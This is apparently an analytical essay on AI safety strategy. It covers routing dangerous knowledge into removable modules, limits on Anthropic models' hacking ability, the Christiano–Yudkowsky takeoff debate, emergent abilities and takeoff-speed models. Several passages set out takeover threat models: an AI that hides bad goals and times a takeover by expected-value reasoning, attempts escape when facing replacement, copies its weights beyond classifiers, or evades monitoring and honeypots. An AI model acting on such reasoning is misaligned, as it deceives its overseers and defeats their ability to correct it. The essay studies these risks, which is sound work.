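Filtering has two drawbacks. Developers have to label an enormous amount of text, and they will miss some of the dangerous material. They also have to train another model from scratch if they want a version with the dangerous knowledge, perhaps for trusted scientists. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of it, which they can switch off.

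In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of it for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, they let only the reserved part change. When it trained on articles that were clearly about something else, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part's parameters to zero.

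This method needed 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology, compared with 13 million for a model put through a standard "unlearning" procedure after training. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million tokens, but the filter removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well.

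The method can also work when some labels are missing. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. Once the labelled Spanish stories had made the reserved part of the model good at Spanish, the unlabelled ones mostly changed that part too. The rest of the model still learned some Spanish, but less than when the researchers just filtered out the labelled Spanish stories.

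Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces sixteen combinations. In their tests, switching off a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject and preserved its other knowledge about as well as leaving the module's data out of training. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

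For a developer in the window, modules would be more convenient than filtering. Alder could switch on the cybersecurity module for a model that repairs software in a sealed-off network, and leave it off in every other copy. But Roland and colleagues haven't tested the method on frontier models, or checked what happens when developers then train the model as an assistant. They also warn that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one by any method if the two overlap heavily.

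### Models released with less hacking ability

Anthropic has tried to limit one dangerous ability in models it sells. In April 2026, it restricted the release of a model called Mythos because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. About a week later, it released another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public. According to ITPro, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, and that they were less advanced than Mythos's. This difference is weak evidence that the efforts worked, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos in general, as The Edge Singapore reported.

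In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a model that only approved organisations can use (The Hacker News, 2026). Fable 5 still has Mythos 5's cyber capabilities, so Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a little misleading. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for dangerous requests and send them to a weaker model. This can prevent misuse as long as nobody gets past the classifiers. It does much less to prevent a takeover, because an AI that escaped with a copy of its own weights would leave the classifiers behind.

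Anthropic's next experiment is more informative about whether dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones. The company chose not to train Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says the model still "improved substantially" at them because it had become more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws in software but was well behind at exploiting them. This comparison comes from Anthropic's own test, which SecurityWeek says measures how well a model can do both with little human help.

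Anthropic says in its assessment of Opus 5 that the model is about as good as Mythos 5 at AI research and development, though neither is close to replacing the company's own researchers. So a model can match another at AI research while being much worse at turning software flaws into attacks.

This is encouraging, but only up to a point. Finding flaws is more useful to defenders than writing attacks, since they need to find a flaw before they can fix it. But it is also the first step in an attack, and Opus 5 gained the ability without any special training. If general improvements can produce that ability, later ones may produce the ability to write attacks too. Someone might also be able to teach Opus 5 to write attacks with a modest amount of extra training, since it can already find the flaws. Anthropic hasn't relied on the gap alone. SecurityWeek reports that classifiers still stop Opus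 5 from writing exploits or testing systems by breaking into them, although the company expects them to block requests about 85% less often than they do with Fable 5.

### Whether an AI can do safety research without the dangerous abilities

An AI that does alignment research has to plan, write code and understand how AI works. It would use the same abilities if it tried to escape from its developer or build a more powerful successor. Whether developers can reduce the danger without losing the research depends on which abilities they try to limit.

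Specialised knowledge is the easiest ability to do without. An AI doesn't need to know how to make a virus more infectious to study why models cheat on tests, so filtering out virology hinders alignment research very little. But this blocks only one of the ways an AI might take over, and the AI could still learn virology later if it got access to the right papers.

Knowledge about AI is much harder to give up. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how AIs could scheme, deceive or sabotage. Rathi and Radford mention removing information about how developers monitor a model's written reasoning and set "honeypots", which are fake opportunities to misbehave. A model that had never read about these topics might be worse at avoiding monitoring and honeypots. It would also be a poor alignment researcher, because these topics are a large part of what alignment researchers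 study.

Alder could divide the work between two models, one trained on material about monitoring and honeypots but limited to answering questions, and another that runs experiments on its own but is trained without that material. But an experiment on honeypots requires a description of a honeypot, so Alder's instructions would give the second model some of the missing information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could make good use of information that researchers gave them.

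It isn't clear how far anyone can separate the harmless uses of coding from the harmful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of abilities so intertwined that filtering may not work. Opus 5 is some evidence that developers can hold back part of the offensive ability, at least for a while, so Yudkowsky's comparison with an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones is too strong here. But much of what Opus 5 learned about software security carried over from its general training.

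Planning may be the hardest ability to remove. Facts about viruses appear in a small share of documents, but people make plans in novels, business reports, computer programs and chess games, so it is hard to imagine what a developer would filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to go along with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower kinds of behaviour. Planning is a skill, so neither claim covers it exactly. *Open Technical Problems* also asks whether models could develop dangerous abilities from entirely harmless data, and nobody knows how often this might happen.

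Developers could leave the planning to people instead, as in Bengio's Scientist AI. This seems workable for research made up of short experiments whose results people can check, but it would greatly reduce how much research the AIs could do. In Greenblatt's example, 12,000 copies of a top-expert AI work on safety at 50 times human speed, so they do 600,000 researcher-days of work every day. If each researcher-day needed one human decision, a company with 1,000 people making these decisions would need 600 from each of them every day. To get decades of research in a few months, the company would have to let the AIs make most of the decisions, which means giving them the long-term planning that the non-agentic designs leave out.

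## Whether small steps in AI produce small steps in its effects

In the Alder example, a slightly higher score makes a model slightly more useful and slightly more dangerous. If that assumption is wrong, a developer could move up the scale in small, careful steps and still go straight from a model that can't do much to one that could take over. Christiano thinks AI's effects will grow roughly in step with its abilities, but Yudkowsky disagrees.

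### Christiano's two premises

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues from two premises:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions of things are easier to make.
2. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. The economy would grow almost as fast, and the AI's owner would have almost as much military power.

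The same goes for the AI before that one, and so on back to today's AI. Incredibly powerful AI should therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. Christiano also gives an economic reason to expect this. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train a weaker AI that would transform the world, because its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months.

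If both premises are true, there will probably be a period when AI is strong enough to help but too weak to be dangerous. An AI not quite able to overpower humanity could do most of what a stronger one could, including safety research. But we can't tell from the premises how long each stage would last.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output has been growing by 3–4% a year, which doubles it in roughly 20 years, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. If people produce 1 unit a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI also produces 1 unit, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier,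 AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total was about 1.01 units. The total almost doubles over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. AI could therefore go from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years and still pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

Christiano wasn't certain that takeoff would be slow even in this sense. Scott Alexander's 2022 article *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

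### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021, then argued about it with Christiano in a chat room. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he accepts that people will always be able to look back and find an earlier system that was nearly as advanced. But he calls the second premise "a massively invalid reasoning step", because an AI with 95% of the technology needn't have 95% of the effect, or even 10%.

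His first example is the nuclear pile that scientists built in Chicago, the first to sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier, it was close to doing so but produced little power. A pile's behavior depends on its *multiplication factor*, the average number of neutrons from each split atom that go on to split another. At a factor of 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size over 10,000 rounds. Raising the factor by only 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the reaction grow about 22,000-fold instead.

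Small technical advances can produce large changes in what a system can do. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not simply slower aeroplanes. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in how well programs played. Chimpanzee brains have at least 95% of the machinery of human brains, but chimpanzees haven't made even 10% of the progress needed to reach the Moon.

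Alexander doubts that the nuclear example applies to AI. Neutrons can die out, but he sees no equivalent in an AI that improves itself. Any AI that can keep finding improvements, however slowly, is already past the critical point. Christiano likewise expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the mediocre stage might last only a month or even an hour.

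Yudkowsky also objects to using world output as the measure. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would change little. He thinks the same is true of much of the economy. In his view, growth could stay close to its usual rate until an AI was powerful enough to ignore governments, at which point everyone would die.

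This is a better objection to Christiano's test than to the window. A company doesn't need a regulator's approval to have its AI look for software flaws or run alignment experiments in its own data centre, so AI could do a great deal of safety work while barely affecting world output.

### What chimpanzees show about AI

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. Being slightly better at science wouldn't have helped them survive or have offspring, so evolution could have missed a simple change that would have made them far better at it. AI developers are looking for usefulness, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up,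 sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. A company trying to make a profit would have hired salespeople years earlier.

Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows something about how intelligence works. Evolution selected human brains for things like making handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can also design nuclear power plants. Relatively few genes separate humans from chimpanzees, so a small change in design can bring a huge range of abilities all at once, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

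He granted that deliberately aiming for general ability should change the curve somewhat. He also thought that *gradient descent*, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train AI, was following a path a bit more like Christiano's. It was producing systems that could do many things shallowly before they could do any deeply.

Christiano has given a good reason why AI might avoid a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans, but he hasn't ruled one out. A lot depends on whether developers are already working on the right kind of design. Christiano thinks AlphaGo broke the trend in Go because individual programmers had been setting the records until a large laboratory took an interest. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI eventually, leaving few easy gains. Yudkowsky thinks total spending is weak evidence on this question, because the Wright brothers were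 competing with everything the world was spending on transport. The crucial design might be one that few developers are pursuing, so somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million.

Christiano made an exception that matters for plans to hold AI back. He thought a very sudden takeoff was likely if people refused, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. The AI itself might hardly have improved that day. This is much like Plan A's "dry tinder" problem.

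### Ability, effect and incentive

People use the word "jump" for at least three things. A jump in ability happens when a model does much better than the trend predicted, as when Alder-2 scores 75 instead of 60. A jump in effect can happen even when ability improves smoothly. If aeroplanes can fly a few miles further every year, one year they become able to cross an ocean.

A small improvement in an AI's abilities can also change which actions are in its interest, and so change its behaviour completely. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants to act against its developers but can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, so it does nothing because it doesn't want to get caught. A slightly better AI, perhaps only two hours later, is sure it can hide everything, so it acts against them.

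Suppose an AI with bad goals would get 100 units of whatever it wants from a successful takeover, nothing from a failed attempt, and 60 from continuing to obey. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* units on average, so it obeys when *p* is 59% and attacks when *p* is 61%. Someone who tested it at 59% would never see it attack.

The AI may also do better by waiting. In a follow-up discussion with Bensinger and Tallinn, Yudkowsky describes an AI that hides its intentions while its chance of success rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. It acts only when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the expected gain. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now, *q* its chance if it can still act next month, and *h* the chance that it loses the opportunity in the meantime, perhaps because its developers replace it. Ignoring other drawbacks of delay, it should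 wait as long as (1 − *h*)*q* is greater than *p*. If *h* is 2% and its chance of success is about to rise from 90% to 95%, waiting gives it a 93.1% chance overall, so it waits. Later, when the chance is about to rise from 99% to 99.5%, waiting gives it only a 97.5% chance, so it acts. Observers would see no effects for months, then very large ones all at once.

By the time such an AI makes its first attempt, it has been past the danger level for a long time, so a developer can't find that level by watching for an attempt.

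The same calculation also gives some reason to expect warnings. An AI whose developers are about to replace it has a large *h*. If *h* is 50% and the AI's chance of success would rise from 20% to 30% next month, waiting gives it only a 15% chance of success. Such an AI might make a risky attempt now, unless obeying was worth more to it. Yudkowsky allows that an AI expecting to be erased might try to escape early. He also thinks it more likely than not that an AI will realise it could gain by taking over before it realises it should hide this, and so will plot openly for a while. He fears that when the open plotting stops, its developers will conclude that their latest training worked.

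Christiano doubts that AIs will hold back. Test scores that rise smoothly can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how AIs will come to think.

### Sudden progress in earlier technologies

Both men appealed to history. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how she and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps in past progress. They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump "moderate" if it equalled 10–100 years and "large" if it equalled at least 100. It calls a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend, which excludes many cases where the data were too noisy or sparse to tell.

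They looked at 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Five of them show how differently a jump in one measure can affect the world:

| Event | What jumped | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | A short message took hours instead of more than a week | The cable worked for about a month. A ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words |
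| The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship | It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship | It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years |
| The Paris Gun, First World War | It fired shells 25 miles high; the earlier record was about 1 mile | It was inaccurate, carried little explosive and served mainly to frighten people |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | They were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT; earlier explosives had reached about 2 | They transformed warfare, though they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction |
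| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | The time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes | Defenders had minutes instead of hours to respond |

Large effects can also come without a sudden jump. Penicillin was a huge advance, but researchers found no sudden change in deaths from syphilis or in how well doctors could treat it. Earlier treatments had already been improving quickly.

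Several of the jumps happened when one ability reached a threshold that made another ability matter. In 1903, the Wright Flyer flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no aeroplane could fly that far without stopping until 1919. By then, aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, and the first to make the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner.

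Grace points out that people could have predicted the jump from missiles by tracking the speed of rockets, because a missile can't travel between continents unless it goes extremely fast. Similarly, Alder might foresee a jump in effect if it tracked the abilities behind the jump and knew how much of each was needed. But it's much harder to know how much of each ability a takeover requires than how fast a missile must go to cross the Atlantic.

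Large, robust jumps appeared in 32% of the trends, but the researchers chose trends where they suspected a jump, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower. The chance of one in any given year was about 0.1% per trend. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged two large jumps per trend, compared with 0.3 for other measures. This fits Christiano's idea that progress is smoother in the things people care about most, although Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. Still, large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends. And in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump of some size.

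Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. Grace suggests that new physics, a massive increase in spending, and the need for a critical mass of material may all have contributed to the jump. In a discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one person argues that people credit the physics too much for the bomb's sudden arrival, because learning to produce enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the progress. Another replies that this argument tries to explain away a real jump by choosing a convenient measure. We can't tell from this history whether general intelligence is more like a chain reaction or more like chess programs. Chess, one of only two AI trends in the survey, progressed so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

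### "Emergent" abilities

The two sides also argued about language models, a closer example. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Branwen replied that the trend hadn't let anyone predict what the models would be able to do. He saw no obvious reason why a model with one score would be useful while a model with a slightly worse score was a toy. Yudkowsky added that some trends might well stay smooth even as the world ended, but nobody would know where on those trend lines the important events were. Christiano offered to make predictions about jobs, income or any benchmark Yudkowsky named.

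In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models didn't have it and larger ones did, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, and then scores rose sharply for larger models.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in reply that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right to score a point, and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent, its chance of scoring is *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 11% when *p* is 80%, 60% when *p* is 95%, and 90% when *p* is 99%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore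 looks like a sudden leap on a graph of the scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

But for some real tasks, partial success doesn't count. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a simulated cyberattack that takes 32 steps. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step and can't recover from a failure, it completes the whole attack only about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to about 19%, and at 99%, to about 73%. An improvement that looks small in a test of single steps could turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. So Schaeffer and colleagues' paper is reassuring about jumps in ability, but it also shows how gradual gains in ability can produce a jump in effects.

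The same arithmetic can apply to useful work, since one wrong step invalidates a proof. But safety researchers can often use partial results. They can fix the flaws an AI finds even if it misses others, or complete an experiment it couldn't finish. To the extent that partial success is useful in research but not in a takeover, AI should become useful before it becomes dangerous. The gap would be smaller for an AI that could attempt a takeover many times or repair its mistakes along the way.

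Later research suggests that scoring doesn't explain every case. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a weaker model on a task can give some warning, because it can bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in a stronger model. In some cases, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That would be useful to Alder, but the next frontier model may involve a larger increase in computing power.

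### Whether Mythos was a jump

The best recent candidate for a jump is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic built and then restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests compared with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

Anthropic also scored the model on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) analyzes the results. Anthropic's models had been improving at a fairly steady rate. If the rate changed at Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it changed at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The "eight months" in the title comes from the second estimate, which depends almost entirely on the difference between two models. Reading from the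 graph, the article estimates the gain at about six months of progress.

A comment under *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures for its next release, Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the earlier trend, within the usual range of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 came too soon to have gained much from Mythos Preview's help and was less capable than that model, so it doesn't show that progress at the frontier had slowed again. Anthropic said in May that Opus 4.8 hadn't moved the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

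Results for hacking are similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models turn known software flaws into attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. But *How good is Mythos?* found that other results were compatible with the model being exactly on trend or several months ahead.

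Part of the jump came from what Anthropic chose to release. Epoch AI notes that an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had saved during development, was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. So there was an intermediate step that most of the world didn't see. Christiano expected something like this in 2021. He said that usefulness would rise smoothly and that companies' arbitrary decisions about when to release models would determine the size of the steps. Alder finds it encouraging that such intermediate versions exist, as long as somebody tests them before training continues.

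It is also unclear what caused the improvement. Anthropic credited human research and said that AI hadn't significantly helped, but kept the details secret. Greenblatt speculated that the company had scaled up or improved pretraining. If Mythos was simply a much bigger model, the improvement may have been a single large step. *Over eight months of progress in two* concludes that the improvement was probably an outlier, but that it made very fast progress seem more plausible.

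The evidence better supports a steeper trend than a lasting break in it. Epoch AI's index was already rising faster before Mythos, and Amodei also describes faster progress since the summer of 2026, rather than one surprising model.

A jump in AI progress could skip the window and still be too small to count as a discontinuity in Grace's survey. Even a moderate discontinuity there has to be at least ten years ahead of trend, while the window might last only months. Alder-2 skipped it by coming out at 75 instead of 60, which put it just under seven months ahead of Alder's usual rate. A jump about as big as Mythos's lead in hacking would be enough to skip the window in this way.

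The effects of Mythos are harder to judge than its scores. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that wanted to secure their software, and at 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's programme also included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the sudden rise in reports may have come partly from a sudden increase in spending. The effect on attackers is also hard to judge, because Anthropic didn't let the public use the model.

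### How the predictions have fared

Christiano predicted in 2021 that there would be "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and that they would greatly speed up programming before anything catastrophic happened. This is roughly what happened. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. These quick guesses are imprecise, and Anthropic thought its overall progress had less than doubled as a result, but AI coding tools clearly became very useful without being able to take over. Christiano underestimated how fast this would happen. He suggested that such tools might start out earning less than $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have brought them to around $300 million by 2026, but they now earn billions.

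Christiano also expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own view. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so Christiano was much closer. But he was wrong to expect that competition would reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's lead and make its shares do worse than those of other AI-related companies. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world.

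Yudkowsky did better on their one formal bet, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this outcome at least twice as likely, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour him by about two to one on this question. This is modest evidence, and it's mostly about speed. The medals came sooner than Christiano expected, but they weren't a sign of a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much too hard for them.

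Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Output has not yet grown that fast, so the prediction is still open. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look much more like Christiano's view of the future than his own. Ordinary growth fits both views for now, since Christiano expects the acceleration to come later.

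The record counts against the idea that AI will be nearly useless until it is dangerous, as it would be if AI closely followed the chimpanzee example. It counts less against Yudkowsky, who said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a big deal within ten years without reaching the kind of general intelligence he fears. His main prediction is about what happens after AI reaches it. Alexander complained that one man expected steady growth and the other expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died, and that the two predictions look the same until the end.

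Christiano asked whether anything would show that Yudkowsky was right before it was too late to matter. Yudkowsky said that in some sad scenarios there might be a sign six months before the end. Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months, and thought the situation would probably be clearer by then anyway. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about whether other people would notice.

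## How long the window would last

Even smooth progress can carry AI through the window before anyone gets much use out of it. The time available is the window's width divided by the speed of progress. If getting from the useful level to the danger level would take three years at the 2024 pace, it would take nine months at four times that pace and three months at twelve times. In three months, a team that needs one month to set up an experiment and two more to discuss the result could do that only once.

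The three-year figure is made up, because nobody has measured the distance between the two levels. The pace of progress may also change within the window. If AI enters the window at the 2024 pace and the pace doubles after each year's worth of progress at that original rate, the three years' worth would take 12, 6 and 3 months, or 21 months in all. The AIs would be most useful in the last three months.

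Forecasts of a very short window usually depend on this kind of acceleration, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that if designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines.

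AI progress comes from using more computing power and from using it more efficiently. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites estimates that AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, while better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. *Effective compute*, the product of computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency, therefore doubles about every 3.7 months.

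AI labour mostly speeds up work on algorithms. It can write code, suggest new designs, run experiments and analyse the results. It can't increase the supply of chips much in the short run, because chip factories take years to build. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a large training run can take months however capable the researchers are, whether human or AI.

Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on the *returns to research effort*. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of an AI's research ability takes more work than the last. But each doubling gives the company a workforce that can do twice as much. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 3 months and the third takes 2.25, so progress keeps speeding up. If each needs 3 times as much work, the second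 takes 6 months and the third takes 9, so progress slows down.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of ability needs less than twice as much work as the last. Let *r* be the number of times ability doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of ability then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, which is less than twice as much when *r* is greater than 1. In Lermen's simplest model, *dC*/*dt* = *kC*, *r* is exactly 1. Research ability *C* grows in proportion to itself, so it doubles at regular intervals.

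This assumes that research needs only labour. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the company gets no more chips, doubling the labour makes research only √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. When each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the company that was accelerating now slows down a little, with successive doublings taking 4 months, then 4.2, then 4.5. A steady supply of new chips could make it accelerate again. So people who agree about how good AI is at research can still disagree about whether there will be an explosion.

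### What the takeoff models predict

Davidson's 2023 model produced the forecast that AI would take three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them. It ranks AIs by effective compute and estimates how much more of it an AI would need to do all jobs than to do 20% of them. Davidson's guesses ranged from 10 times to a billion times as much, with the most weight around 10,000 times. The model then simulates how quickly investment, better chips and AI's own research would close that gap.

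In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a rough calculation to explain why the last stretch would be so fast. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers can double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. If this becomes 100 times harder by the time AI can do everything a human researcher can, a doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that could train such an AI could also run about 100 million copies, which would complete the doubling in about a month at most.

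Davidson didn't assume that all these copies would be fully productive. The model uses a standard economic formula, which for two equally important inputs is

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is research output, *L* is labour, *K* is everything else research needs, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Davidson used −0.5, a value from similar cases in economics, which means a shortage of one input limits how much the other can add. Even so, Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow within 1–12 months of AI that could do nearly all intellectual work as well as a human professional. Alexander found it hard to prevent the explosion by changing one assumption at a time, although the model's "conservative" settings did prevent it.

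The model's dates now look too late. Davidson expected investors to start taking AI seriously around 2034 and AI to do much of its own research around 2040. Alexander already thought in 2023 that the 2034 date was much too late. The model's predicted speed for the final stage has not yet been tested.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and estimated how much progress it could then make through better software alone. They gave about a 60% chance that it would make more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth. If they are right, and full automation comes no later than the start of the window, AI would probably cross a window spanning three years' worth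 of progress in under a year.

The AI Futures Project's default forecast has two months between top-expert AI and superintelligence, which is towards the fast end of Davidson's old range. The project's takeoff model also includes an earlier milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which Lifland defines as an AI that can fully automate AI research, but not necessarily other jobs.

The window could be shorter or longer than the two months, because top-expert AI may already be past the danger level, and AI may be useful for safety work well before it reaches that level. If the useful level comes early, much of the window falls in the slower part of takeoff. For plans that need AI to do original alignment research, the useful level comes later, when AI progress is faster.

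### How fast AI was progressing in late 2026

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

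Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

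At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a three-year window would last about 19 months, with a confidence interval of 13 to 24 months. That is still enough time for a lot of research if the pace stays the same.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was also more cautious in its public account than in its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section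 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration because of what it expected from future models.

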